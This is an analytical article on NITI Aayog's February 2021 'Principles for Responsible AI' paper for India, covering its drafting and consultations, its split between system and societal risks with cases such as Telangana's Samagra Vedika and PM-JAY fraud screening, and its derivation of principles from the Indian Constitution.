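# NITI Aayog's "Principles for Responsible AI" (India, February 2021)

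## What the paper is, how it was written and what force it has

NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1*, subtitled *Principles for Responsible AI*, is a policy paper on how India should manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). NITI Aayog (the National Institution for Transforming India), the Indian government's policy think tank, published it in February 2021. NITI Aayog divides the risks of AI into those that a particular system causes and those to society at large. It recommends seven principles: safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and the protection and reinforcement of positive human values. It traces these principles to the Indian Constitution through constitutional morality, the doctrine that courts follow the Constitution's values over prevailing social opinion when the two conflict.

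The paper is not legally binding. In India, Parliament and the state legislatures make statutes, and ministries and regulators make rules under powers that those statutes give them. NITI Aayog is an advisory body and cannot make law. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring the seven principles, and a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue on the principles alone. NITI Aayog accordingly offers principles that stakeholders "may" use, and describes the checklist in the appendix as "only intended to serve as a guide". Amitabh Kant, then its chief executive, wrote that he hoped the document would start a dialogue.

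By then NITI Aayog was not in charge of the government's AI policy either. For some time it had been unclear whether NITI Aayog or the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) was responsible for the planned national AI programme. According to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, a committee under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser gave MeitY the role in September 2020. The paper came out five months later, so its effect depended on whether MeitY and the regulators chose to adopt it.

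### From the 2018 budget to the 2020 draft

The paper grew out of a plan to spread AI. The Finance Minister gave NITI Aayog its mandate for this work in the 2018–19 budget speech, and in June 2018 NITI Aayog released the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, a discussion paper with the theme "AI for All". As NITI Aayog later summarised it, the strategy covered four areas: research, training workers, helping organisations adopt AI, and guidelines for responsible AI. It named health, education, agriculture, smart cities and mobility as the sectors where government should lead. Responsible use mattered in that plan partly because people adopt technology they trust. NITI Aayog uses the same reasoning throughout the 2021 paper, where it quotes an Accenture estimate that AI could add $957 billion to India's economy in 2035, and a Capgemini survey in which customers rated companies more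 highly when they thought the companies' AI was ethical.

Public work on the guidelines began with a workshop on 13 December 2019, run by the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which works on technology policy. According to the Forum's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* (2020), NITI Aayog developed a working document from the workshop, presented it to AI ethics experts from around the world on 21 July 2020, and then released it for public comment.

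That working document, NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), is a set of slides with a notice that the content "does not necessarily reflect the views of NITI Aayog". The final paper has no such notice. Kant signed its introduction and Rajiv Kumar, the vice chairman, signed its foreword, so the paper is NITI Aayog's own position, whatever its legal force. Kumar said the whole consultation took 15 months and included talks between ministries, one-to-one interviews and the public round.

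### Who shaped it

SFLC.in, a legal services organisation that works on digital freedoms, complained that NITI Aayog had relied on experts without naming them. It argued that a state body should consult openly on a framework this important. On 5 August 2020, SFLC.in filed a request under the Right to Information Act, India's freedom of information law. Its *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI* reports that NITI Aayog disclosed the December 2019 workshop, which it had left out of the draft, and named some of the speakers. They included Sanjay S. Sharma of the consultancy Accenture and Amit Sethi of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay in December, and John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE in July. SFLC.in added that the only civil society organisations at the July meeting were the Observer Research Foundation and Vidhi, a legal policy centre.

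The final paper partly answers the complaint. NITI Aayog credits two of its staff, Rohit Satish and Tanay Mahindru, with contributing to the writing. It calls the World Economic Forum's centre its "knowledge partner" and names Kay Firth-Butterfield and Arunima Sarkar there. It also acknowledges "legal inputs enabled by Microsoft", which leaves unclear whether Microsoft's lawyers drafted anything or the company arranged for others to do it.

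A longer list of thanks includes both people and institutions, among them Google, Sethi, Havens, Vidhi, MeitY and the Reserve Bank of India. It also includes Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, whose team contributed to this paper and its sequel, according to CeRAI, a research centre at the same institute. NITI Aayog does not say who advised on what, so outsiders cannot judge how far Google and Microsoft, which both sell AI, influenced official guidance on it. The appendix on transparency describes three schemes for documenting AI systems and datasets, all from Google, Microsoft and IBM. This is weak evidence of influence, since an independent author might well have picked the same ones.

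### What changed between draft and final paper

The names of the seven principles did not change between the draft and the final paper. Tanvi and Prakash, in *Summary and Analysis of NITI Aayog's Responsible AI Report*, listed them from the first public version and remarked that NITI Aayog had not explained them. The final paper explains each in a sentence or more. In the draft, NITI Aayog had also proposed that a research institution manage and update the principles, but in the final paper it deferred both updating and enforcement to Part 2, which followed in August 2021.

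The basis for the principles changed more. In the draft, NITI Aayog based them on "the core principle of ensuring AI is used beneficially". In the final paper, it based them on ensuring that AI systems "are designed in a manner that enables fundamental rights", meaning the rights in Part III of the Constitution, which courts can enforce, mostly against the State. Suppose a welfare office uses fraud-detection software that saves a great deal of public money but wrongly cuts off a few claimants. The office could call the software beneficial on balance, but it would find it much harder to argue that the software enables the rights of those claimants.

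NITI Aayog also replaced one word in its list of risks from particular systems. The second item in the draft was whether "users" could understand why a system already in use had made a specific decision. In the final paper, it is whether "the relevant stakeholders" can, and these now include auditors, regulators and the people the decision affects.

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian research organisation, had asked for both changes in its response to the consultation, *Comments on the Working Document*, by Mohandas, Basu and Tandon. CIS wanted AI systems "designed in a manner to enable fundamental rights", and NITI Aayog adopted almost the same phrase. CIS also objected to the word "user", because when police run facial recognition, the user is the officer, while the consequences fall on the people whose faces the system scans. It also asked for a definition of AI, which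 the draft lacked and the final paper has.

The closeness of the wording makes it plausible that CIS caused all these changes, but there is no proof. NITI Aayog does not mention CIS in the final paper or give reasons for the changes, and it was hearing from ministries and many other experts over the same months. The draft also already contained the language of rights. In one slide, NITI Aayog derived the principles from the Constitution, and CIS was asking it to apply that approach to the other slides. NITI Aayog kept the distinction between direct and indirect impacts even though CIS had called it unclear.

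It is also unclear which draft CIS read. Mohandas and colleagues posted their comments on 14 August 2020, but NITI Aayog did not upload the copy now on its website until November. That copy differs from the first public version in at least one respect, the deadline for comments. The November copy gives 20 August, while India TV's *AI expected to boost India's annual growth by 1.3 per cent*, a news agency report on the first version, gives 10 August. The report also quotes a sentence about teaching AI ethics at universities that is missing from the running text of the November copy. More importantly, CIS criticised a principle of "AI not causing harm", where the November copy has beneficial use. CIS may have been paraphrasing, or NITI Aayog may have revised the line once before it settled on fundamental rights. Either way, NITI Aayog clearly moved to rights, but the wording it started from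 is less certain than the two surviving documents suggest.

### What the paper means by AI

NITI Aayog takes its definition of AI from the 2018 strategy, which describes "a constellation of technologies" that let machines imitate the human abilities to "sense, comprehend and act". A machine senses when it processes images or sound, comprehends when it analyses language or draws inferences from what it has collected, and acts when it takes a decision or does something in the physical world. Learning from experience adds to these abilities. CIS had suggested a narrower definition, under which AI is a learning system that people can use in making decisions and acting on them. NITI Aayog's definition could also cover software that follows hand-written rules and never learns.

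The paper covers only narrow AI, which NITI Aayog defines as systems "designed to solve specific challenges that would ordinarily require domain experts". Software that screens scans for cancer is an example. The paper explicitly excludes artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that could match people across most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. This was a reasonable way to keep the subject manageable in 2021, but the definition fits less well with a general-purpose chatbot that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions, because nobody designed it for one specific challenge. NITI Aayog also notes that the system risks it discusses arise mainly from decisions that algorithms take, so it gives only passing attention to the text and images that AI systems generate.

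Several of those risks stem from what engineers call the black box problem. Suppose a bank wants software to predict which borrowers will repay. In traditional statistics, a programmer has a large say in which factors count and how they affect the prediction. In machine learning, the developers give the system thousands of past cases. Each case has inputs, called features, such as income and repayment history, and a label that records whether the borrower repaid. The system learns from these cases how the features relate to the labels. As models grow more complex, that relationship becomes harder for anyone to follow, including the developers. People then cannot fully understand how the system reaches its decisions or reliably predict what it will decide next.

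Some machine learning systems don't have this problem. NITI Aayog points out that developers can often do a similar job with methods closer to explicit rules, though perhaps with much lower accuracy. If the bank chooses a simpler model, it may misjudge more borrowers, but a loan officer can tell a rejected applicant what counted against her, and she can dispute it.

### How it would regulate

NITI Aayog begins its discussion of law with the point that many of the harms people fear from AI are familiar. If a government department rejects job applicants because of their caste, it discriminates, whether an official or a computer model made the selection. Anti-discrimination laws do not specify how an organisation makes its decisions, so NITI Aayog infers that they cover decisions by AI too, particularly where the organisation already has a constitutional or legal duty to be unbiased.

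That does not make the existing laws adequate. The Consumer Protection Act, an example from the draft, provides for accountability, but India would still need a framework for assigning it when an AI system causes harm. In the draft, NITI Aayog held that existing legislation covers most of the consequences of the system risks. It was more cautious in the final paper, finding relevant law only "in certain cases" and accepting that some aspects of algorithmic decisions may need new protections. MeitY kept the preference for existing law when it issued the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Its secretary, S. Krishnan, said, "Our focus remains on using existing legislation wherever possible" (Republic World, 2025).

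NITI Aayog would combine non-binding guidance, such as the principles themselves, with binding rules that get stricter as the risk of the use rises, rather than apply one rule to every use of AI. It argues that regulation has tended to lag behind technology and that lawmakers do not yet understand the risks well enough to design detailed rules that will last. According to the World Economic Forum, the experts at the 2020 consultations favoured a similar scheme. The Forum also warned that letting companies certify themselves could not replace more direct measures.

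The paper's weak point is that it does not define a scale of risk, as the Observer Research Foundation observed, whereas the European Union's approach sorts uses into levels from minimal to unacceptable. Without a scale, a hospital or a police force cannot work out from the paper how strict its own rules should be. NITI Aayog also treats poor understanding of the risks as a reason to go slowly with law, though Mohandas and colleagues thought it could be a reason to go slowly with AI. They wanted the government to consider a moratorium where a use might do great harm and nobody can predict its effects, as in policing and the courts, but the final paper does not propose one.

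At the time, India had neither a general law on AI nor general guidance on it. NITI Aayog considered the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019 the nearest thing to a law, but Parliament had not passed it. A few sectors had made a start. The clearest example is the securities market, which is regulated by the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). SEBI issued a circular to stockbrokers, exchanges and depositories in January 2019, and another to mutual funds and the companies that manage them in May 2019. Both set out how firms had to report the AI and machine learning systems they offered or used. SEBI wanted an inventory of what was on the market to guide later policy. As NITI Aayog describes them, the circulars required disclosure and did not restrict which systems a firm could run. Unlike NITI Aayog, however, SEBI had authority over the firms that received its circulars.

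## Risks from a particular system and risks to society at large

NITI Aayog classifies AI risks by whether they affect people directly or indirectly. "Systems considerations" are risks that directly affect people subject to a specific AI system's decisions, and they usually result from the system's design, development or deployment. "Societal considerations" are indirect risks from the overall use of AI in society. They can affect people who never deal with any particular system, and NITI Aayog adds that they may need government policy. For example, the privacy of a patient's scans is a systems consideration when software screens her for cancer, while a widespread drop in hospitals' hiring of radiologists because of such software would be a societal consideration.

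NITI Aayog names seven systems considerations and two societal ones. It drew them from expert consultations, a review of AI deployments around the world and interviews with agencies that use AI in India. It acknowledges that the causes of these considerations overlap.

### Understanding, explanation and bias

The first systems consideration is whether developers understand a system well enough to deploy it safely. They usually test a machine learning model on examples held back from its training data. Those examples tend to share the quirks of the training data, so a model can score well by relying on a coincidence that disappears in real use. NITI Aayog's example is an image classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies. It did reasonably well on test images, but an analysis showed that it was responding to the background, not the animal.

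NITI Aayog leaves out that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They picked the 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow or the background. After the researchers showed them which parts of each image had determined the prediction, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the background.

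The experiment therefore doesn't show how often developers make this mistake by accident. It does provide evidence, from a small sample, that explanations help trained people catch it. In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues give an example that better suits NITI Aayog's purpose. They note that many researchers working with a well-known collection of newsgroup posts had unwittingly published classifiers that would not work on other text.

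The second consideration is that a developer may understand a system in general and still be unable to explain a particular decision, such as why it refused someone a loan. This black box problem matters most where a single decision has large effects, as in credit, insurance or access to government services. Without an explanation, the rejected applicant doesn't know what to challenge in court, an auditor can't check the decision, and the developer can't find the source of an error. NITI Aayog illustrates this with Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment. Doctors learned nothing new when its advice matched their own view and assumed it was wrong when it didn't, so many hospitals abandoned it. The example shows why unexplained advice is hard to sell, but it is a weaker illustration of the harm to individuals, because the doctors were free to ignore the advice, whereas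 a rejected borrower can't ignore the bank's decision.

NITI Aayog calls the third consideration "consistency across stakeholders", by which it means bias. A system may treat people differently because of caste, sex or religion even when they are alike in every way relevant to the decision. Human decisions are biased too, but one AI system can repeat the same bias across a very large number of cases. In 2015 Amazon experimented with software that rated job applicants by the patterns in ten years of résumés. Most of the résumés came from men, and the company had historically preferred men, so the software rated men higher. NITI Aayog also mentions a passport photo checker that had trouble telling whether people of Asian descent had blinked, mostly because its training data contained too few Asian faces. More varied photographs would probably have improved the passport checker, but more of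 the same résumés would only have reinforced the bias in Amazon's software.

### Accountability, privacy and security

One organisation may supply the data for an AI system, another may train the model and a third may put it to use. A person who wants to sue over a harm must first establish who caused it. NITI Aayog argues that if nobody faces consequences for errors, firms have less reason to prevent them. Its main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in 2018 while in self-driving mode. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber rarely checked how its safety drivers behaved and had removed a second operator from the car.

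NITI Aayog concludes that liability was difficult to determine. But US investigators reconstructed what went wrong in some detail, so the difficulty lay in dividing the blame among known failures. In its other example, a Hong Kong investor, Li Kin-kan, lost more than $20 million in a day through an AI-led trading system and sued the firm that managed it for allegedly exaggerating what the system could do. This case has even less to do with the black box problem, because a court can judge a seller's promises without tracing trades back through the software.

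AI systems pose privacy risks because they need a great deal of data, and a firm may use personal details without asking the people concerned. Clearview AI, an American start-up, copied more than 3 billion images from social media to train facial recognition software for the police. An outsider can also work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, without knowing the model's internal design. Researchers call this a membership inference attack. If a diagnostic model was trained on data from hospital patients, learning that a woman's record was included could reveal that she had the disease the model diagnoses.

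Security risks come from people who deliberately attack the system. They may corrupt its training data, steal the model or prepare inputs that make it fail. In one experiment that NITI Aayog cites, a classifier correctly labelled a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added a small amount of noise to the image, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, so checking for low confidence would not have caught the error. NITI Aayog warns that a similar attack on a self-driving car could cause an accident.

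### Wrongful exclusion

The remaining systems consideration concerns people who lose a service or benefit because a system gets their case wrong. AI systems work with probabilities, so they will probably make some errors. NITI Aayog points out that a system with high accuracy may still do badly on other measures.

Suppose, for example, that 100,000 people claim a benefit and 95,000 of them are eligible. A screening system wrongly flags 3% of the eligible claimants and correctly flags 80% of the ineligible ones.

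| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 2,850 | 92,150 | 95,000 |
| Ineligible | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 6,850 | 93,150 | 100,000 |

The system is right about 96,150 people, which makes it 96.15% accurate. But 2,850 of the 6,850 people it flags, or about 42%, are eligible. Eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by 19 to 1, so even a low error rate among them means many are wrongly flagged. Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, since a system that flagged nobody would score 95%.

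The harm these errors do depends on what happens after a system flags a case. NITI Aayog's Indian example is Pradhan Mantri Jan Arogya Yojana (PM-JAY), the public health insurance scheme. Patients pay nothing at participating hospitals, which the scheme pays directly. An AI system flags claims that may be fraudulent and sends its reasons to the state's anti-fraud unit, which investigates. The patient is treated without delay either way, so a mistaken flag delays only the hospital's payment, which is held until the unit has settled its queries.

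The National Health Authority, which manages the scheme, also addressed the problem when it contracted for the software. Bids earned up to 8% of their marks for how well the product could adapt to feedback to reduce false positives (honest claims that it flags) and handle errors. Part of the vendor's pay depended on the ratio of true positives to "the total amount of cases". If that means all the cases flagged, the vendor earned less by flagging carelessly. But the contract also set a minimum number and value of frauds for the system to find, which gave the vendor a reason to flag more claims.

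False positives are a serious problem for this scheme because proven fraud is rare. Medical Dialogues' *Rs 562.4 crore fake claims under AB-PMJAY* (2025) reports government figures of about 270,000 fraudulent claims from private hospitals among 66.6 million claims processed, or 0.4%. At the error rates in the invented example, about nine in ten flagged claims would be honest. The real rates may be much better, and some fraud surely goes undetected. PM-JAY is good evidence that an agency can design for error, but NITI Aayog gives no figures for how many errors the system makes.

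A later tender for new fraud analytics had a different emphasis. In it, the National Health Authority (2025) declared "zero tolerance" of fraud and said it would select the qualified bidder with the lowest cost. Better handling of errors would not help a qualified firm at that final step, though the payment terms also provide for scoring and penalising vendors. By the end of May 2026, the government had removed 2,359 hospitals from the scheme for breaking its guidelines, according to Outlook Money (2026), though not necessarily because of an AI flag. A hospital that expects delays and disputes might become reluctant to admit PM-JAY patients, in which case patients would bear some of the harm after all.

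### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

Telangana, a state in southern India, uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check who is eligible for welfare. The system combines records from up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. If a profile shows that a family owns a car, for example, the system tags the family as ineligible for subsidised food. The state introduced Samagra Vedika into the food scheme in 2016. NITI Aayog's 2020 draft lists the Telangana government as an example of growing public interest in AI.

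The hard part is deciding which records belong to the same person, because databases spell names differently and often share no common identity number (Amnesty International, 2024). Software compares pairs of records and scores their similarity, and someone must choose the score at which two records count as a match. A loose threshold catches more people who hide a car or a second pension, but it also assigns more cars to people who have none. A strict threshold has the opposite effect. Amnesty International argues that a government is under pressure to set a loose threshold, because the savings from removing people have to justify the system's cost.

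The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. The system wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and in 2021 officials rejected her application to renew the family's food card. She found the real owner of the car, and the officials accepted that there had been an error. They then refused her again, saying the family earned too much, which according to the reporters was also untrue.

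The rate of such errors is disputed. The state cancelled about 1.9 million cards. In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered it to verify all of them in the field. By July 2022, 491,899 people had applied for verification, and the state had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center report concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected, whereas the government claims that the system attaches a house or vehicle to the wrong person in under 5% of cases.

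That conclusion is too strong, because the 7.5% is a share of only the applications that officials had processed. People with a good case were probably more likely to apply, but many wronged families may never have applied, or officials may have wrongly accepted the system's result again when they did. The true share could therefore be higher or lower. Samagra Vedika also may not have caused every cancellation. The News Minute reported that the state had relied on a computer algorithm, but the court's order does not mention one and concerns cancellation without a hearing. The safest conclusion is that the state wrongly took food cards from thousands of families and that the system caused an unknown number of those errors, of which the reporters themselves confirmed three.

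Jayesh Ranjan, the state's senior official for information technology, defended the algorithm in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), saying it filtered out spurious applications with an efficiency of up to 95%, compared with 84% before. He seems to mean the share of ineligible applicants that it catches. In the invented example, raising that share from 80% to 95% would still leave 2,850 eligible people on the list. An independent audit would help, but the state refused to release the source code, saying the vendor had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year preparing to test the vendor's general matching software with made-up records but could not afford access. In January 2024, South First reported that Telangana was inviting applications for new cards and using the same system to assess them.

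NITI Aayog recommends that decisions this serious involve humans and that people have a way to object to them. Telangana formally had human involvement, since officials still had to verify claims in person and could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence. Agreeing with the system required neither, so it was easier. NITI Aayog does warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but it does not explain how to keep human checks effective despite it. In Telangana the family lost its food first and then had to prove that it was poor, whereas PM-JAY continues the benefit until an investigator has established fraud.

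### Jobs and psychological profiling

The first societal consideration is AI's effect on jobs. NITI Aayog cites forecasts that machines could take over many of the tasks Indian workers do, and reports that automation spread during the pandemic. It considers the evidence incomplete and proposes that the government study the effects on the ground and track how jobs change. It also proposes that the government help people adapt through lifelong learning and education reform, and protect people in new kinds of work, such as gig workers. Its last proposal is a long-term strategy for the economic gains from AI, including research, training and faster adoption.

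The last step may conflict with the others, because faster adoption may also speed up the loss of jobs. NITI Aayog does not say how the government should choose if they do conflict, or who should get help first. Mohandas and colleagues, of CIS, had pointed out in 2020 that few women hold formal jobs in India and that those who do face a proportionally greater risk from automation. They wanted training programmes to take account of caste, income and geography as well, but the four steps do not include this.

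The second societal consideration is the malicious use of psychological profiling, illustrated by the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. About 270,000 people installed a Facebook app that paid them to take a psychological survey. The app collected their answers, likes and profile information, along with information about their Facebook friends, who had not consented. It gathered data on up to 87 million people, including 562,455 in India. Cambridge Analytica allegedly matched survey answers with profiles to infer people's psychological traits, then used those traits to target them with political messages.

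NITI Aayog describes this as a violation of user choice and of the democratic process. The figures measure how far the data spread, but NITI Aayog offers no evidence on whether the messages changed anyone's vote. It also proposes no steps against profiling, although its 2020 draft had noted that the data protection bill would place duties on social media companies. The draft had also called for research into detecting propaganda and hate speech in local languages, and cited Myanmar, where hate speech and fake news on online platforms led to ethnic violence. The final chapter on societal considerations contains none of this.

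### Whether the division holds

Mohandas and colleagues found the distinction between direct and indirect impacts unclear, since the overall deployment of AI could also have "a very real and tangible impact on lives". For example, a clerk replaced by software is harmed as directly as an applicant rejected by it. CIS proposed distinguishing direct discrimination, where someone uses the technology to discriminate on purpose, from disparate impact, where the discriminatory effect is unintended.

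The objection to the words "direct" and "indirect" is fair, but CIS overlooked that the division helps identify who has to act. If a screening system confuses two men with similar names, its developer can change the matching rule and the welfare office can check before it cancels a card. But if automation shrinks a whole occupation, no developer can fix that by improving one model, so the government has to respond. CIS's alternative helps decide how much blame someone deserves for discrimination, but it doesn't cover security attacks, leaks of medical records or general job losses.

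Profiling fits the division less neatly. Taking the friends' data without their consent was a privacy breach, which is a systems consideration, and Facebook could have prevented it by limiting the data apps could collect. The damage to an election is societal because it affects every voter, including those who have never used Facebook. NITI Aayog recognises the overlap, and its discussion of privacy refers the reader to the societal chapter for the effects on democracy. The division still works if it is used to classify harms rather than whole events, but it is less useful here because a single change by one company would have reduced both harms.

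General-purpose chatbots, which fall outside the paper's focus on narrow AI, are even harder to fit into its distinction between system and societal risks. A chatbot that gives a man bad medical advice does not make a decision about him the way a welfare system does. He would be covered by the looser wording in NITI Aayog's introduction, which applies systems considerations to anyone "interacting with a specific AI system". But that wording would fit Elaine Herzberg badly, since she was only crossing a road when a self-driving car hit her. A workable test would need to cover both people.

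A chatbot with millions of users that leans slightly towards one political party is harder to classify. Each conversation may do too little harm for anyone to complain, but the combined effect on an election could be large. That makes the bias a societal risk by NITI Aayog's test, and so a matter for government policy. But the cause would be the design of one system, and its developer would be the first able to correct it.

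## How the paper derives its principles from the Constitution

NITI Aayog makes its constitutional argument in a few pages near the end of the paper. It has four steps:

1. To be effective, principles for AI must rest on values that the nation accepts.
2. The courts have identified those values with constitutional morality.
3. The risks the paper describes are matters that the Constitution already covers, mostly through fundamental rights.
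4. India can therefore derive principles against those risks from the Constitution and the laws made under it.

Mohandas and colleagues at CIS welcomed this approach in the 2020 draft. They called the draft the first policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights, where earlier ones had relied on vaguer notions such as "ethical AI". One advantage of the approach is that Indian courts have decided equality cases for decades, so people who disagree about whether an AI system treats someone fairly can look at how judges settled similar disputes.

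### Constitutional morality

B.R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted the Constitution, used the phrase "constitutional morality" in a speech in November 1948. He took it from George Grote, a historian of ancient Greece, who used it to mean respect for a constitution's forms and procedures, even among political rivals. Judges later gave it the broader meaning that NITI Aayog relies on.

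The Naz Foundation, an organisation working on HIV, challenged section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, a colonial law that made gay sex a crime. The government defended the law partly by arguing that Indian society disapproved of homosexuality. In July 2009 the Delhi High Court ruled that public disapproval could not justify restricting fundamental rights, and that only constitutional morality might. It held that section 377 violated Articles 14, 15 and 21 insofar as it punished consenting adults for having sex in private.

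NITI Aayog wrongly attributes this judgment to the Supreme Court, which reversed it in December 2013. A two-judge bench upheld section 377 and left any change to Parliament. It gave weight to how small a share of the population the law affected. In September 2018, in *Navtej Singh Johar v. Union of India*, a five-judge bench of the same court unanimously overruled the 2013 decision. It held that a minority's rights do not depend on its size or on the majority's approval.

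The mistake only slightly weakens the argument, because *Navtej Johar* was binding law by 2021. But it makes the doctrine look more settled than it was, since the Supreme Court's rejection of the High Court's conclusion stood for nearly five years.

The doctrine is useful for AI because a system can work well for most people and badly for a few. Suppose most residents of a city are happy with police software that wrongly singles out members of one small migrant community. Neither the residents' approval nor the software's good average accuracy would justify the harm to the migrants.

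Constitutional morality fits less well with the first step of the argument, which appeals to the nation's "accepted value system", because judges invoke it when many people do not accept the value at stake. NITI Aayog must mean the values that India accepted by adopting the Constitution, whatever most Indians think now. This reading makes the argument consistent, but it also means that a system can respect constitutional morality and still be unpopular, or the reverse. The argument therefore gives no assurance that responsible AI will win the public trust that NITI Aayog hopes for.

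### The articles

Article 14 forbids the State to deny anyone equality before the law or the equal protection of the laws. The State may still treat groups differently if the distinction between them is clear and rationally connected to the law's purpose. A welfare office can treat car owners differently because owning a car is some evidence of income, but it has no such reason to treat a man differently because his name resembles a car owner's, as happened to Bismillah Bee's husband in Telangana.

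The paper makes Articles 15 and 16, which prohibit discrimination, look broader than they are. Article 15 forbids the State to discriminate against citizens solely because of their religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. Article 16 adds descent and residence, but it covers only jobs under the State. The paper combines the two lists and applies them to "education, employment, access to public spaces, etc." This could easily mislead a reader into thinking that Article 16 binds private employers.

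NITI Aayog notes that Article 15 also permits affirmative action for disadvantaged groups, including the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. But developers who remove caste from their data altogether cannot apply a caste quota or measure whether the system makes more errors about Dalits.

A system can also discriminate without any data on caste, by relying on surnames or addresses that correlate with it. The word "only" in Article 15 seemed to allow this. In March 2021, a month after the paper came out, the Supreme Court held in *Nitisha v. Union of India*, a case about women army officers, that the Constitution prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule burdens one group more than others. That ruling strengthens NITI Aayog's argument.

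Under Article 21, the State may deprive a person of life or personal liberty only by a procedure established by law. NITI Aayog mentions the rights to privacy and healthcare, which courts have read into the article. According to various High Courts, the right to healthcare includes access to health insurance. NITI Aayog leaves out the Supreme Court's ruling in *Maneka Gandhi* (1978) that the procedure must be fair, just and reasonable. That ruling would have been a good basis for the paper's advice that people should be able to object to an AI system's decision.

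Article 38 directs the State to reduce inequalities of income, status and opportunity. It is a directive principle, one of the goals in Part IV of the Constitution that should guide governments but that courts cannot enforce. A clerk who loses her job to software cannot sue under Article 38, but the article can still support a recommendation to the government, such as offering retraining. NITI Aayog mistakenly lists Article 38 under fundamental rights and credits it with the State's duty to seek a living wage for workers, which is in Article 43.

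NITI Aayog cites no constitutional article or court case for transparency and accountability. Mohandas and colleagues argued that the Constitution requires the State to explain administrative decisions it makes with AI. NITI Aayog could also have used Article 19, on freedom of speech, from which the Supreme Court has derived a right to information about government, but it does not list that article.

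The constitutional articles strongly support equality, non-discrimination and privacy, and give some support to transparency, but the full list of seven principles does not follow from them. NITI Aayog kept the seven names from the draft even though it changed their stated basis, and its vice chairman wrote that the paper drew on "similar global initiatives". NITI Aayog says only that the principles "may be derived" from the Constitution. The paper is better described as choosing familiar principles and finding constitutional support for most of them.

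### What the right to privacy requires

NITI Aayog states that the Supreme Court has recognised a right to privacy but does not name the case, *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, had challenged Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity scheme. The government replied that the Constitution did not guarantee privacy, citing judgments from 1954 and 1962. On 24 August 2017, nine judges unanimously rejected that argument and held that privacy is part of both the right to life and liberty under Article 21 and the other freedoms in Part III.

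The right is not absolute. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, writing for four of the judges, held that the State must meet three conditions before it interferes with privacy:

- **Legality:** a law must authorise the interference.
- **Legitimate aim:** the State must be pursuing a proper public purpose.
- **Proportionality:** the means must have a rational connection to that purpose and not go further than it requires.

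In a separate opinion, Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added procedural safeguards against abuse, so some lawyers describe a test with three parts and others count the safeguards as a fourth.

Police use of face recognition shows how the test works. In 2021, police in Hyderabad photographed the activist S.Q. Masood in a public place. Masood, who also brought the Telangana food card case, petitioned the Telangana High Court against the state's use of face recognition. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group that helped to draft the petition, summarises his arguments in *Telangana HC issues notice in challenge to FRT*. He argues that no law authorises the technology, that it is unnecessary and disproportionate, and that nothing prevents its misuse.

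The police replied that they used the technology to prevent crime and to identify suspects and missing people, according to MediaNama (2023). Those aims are legitimate, but legality is harder for the police to show. South First's *How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance* reports that they relied on two statutes about collecting data from convicted people, and on a Delhi High Court case that accepted the technology for tracing missing children. Masood was a passer-by, and one of the statutes dates from 2022, after the police had photographed him. The court's approval of one use also doesn't replace a law authorising others.

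Proportionality depends on how the police use the system. Comparing one suspect's photograph with a database of offenders affects far fewer people than scanning everyone in a street. If the police scan 100,000 passers-by, ten of whom are wanted, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, it will flag about 100 innocent people and at most ten wanted ones. The court would also need to know who approves a search, how long the police keep the images and who checks for misuse. In January 2022 the High Court asked the state to respond, but no ruling appears to have followed.

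NITI Aayog's privacy principle would settle almost none of this. It says organisations should protect the privacy and security of data "used for training the system" and limit access to authorised people. A passer-by's face is usually not training data, because the police scan it after the system has been trained. The police could satisfy the principle by securing the training data and restricting access to trained officers, even if no law authorised the scans.

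The appendix goes somewhat further and includes instructions for organisations to identify the data collection laws that apply to them and to use only the data they need for training. But it does not cover whether the State should be collecting the information at all, which the *Puttaswamy* test is mainly meant to decide.

### Whether the rights bind private companies

Most fundamental rights restrain the State, but private companies build and use much of India's AI. If a private firm used hiring software like Amazon's, which rated male applicants higher, a rejected woman could not rely on Article 16, because it covers only public employment. This is a serious problem for the paper because it derives principles for every "stakeholder" from fundamental rights.

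Some constitutional rights bind private parties. Under Article 15(2), nobody may exclude citizens from shops, restaurants, hotels or places of public entertainment because of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. In 2011 the Supreme Court read "shops" broadly enough to include private providers of services such as education. Article 15(2) might well cover an app that refused customers because of their caste.

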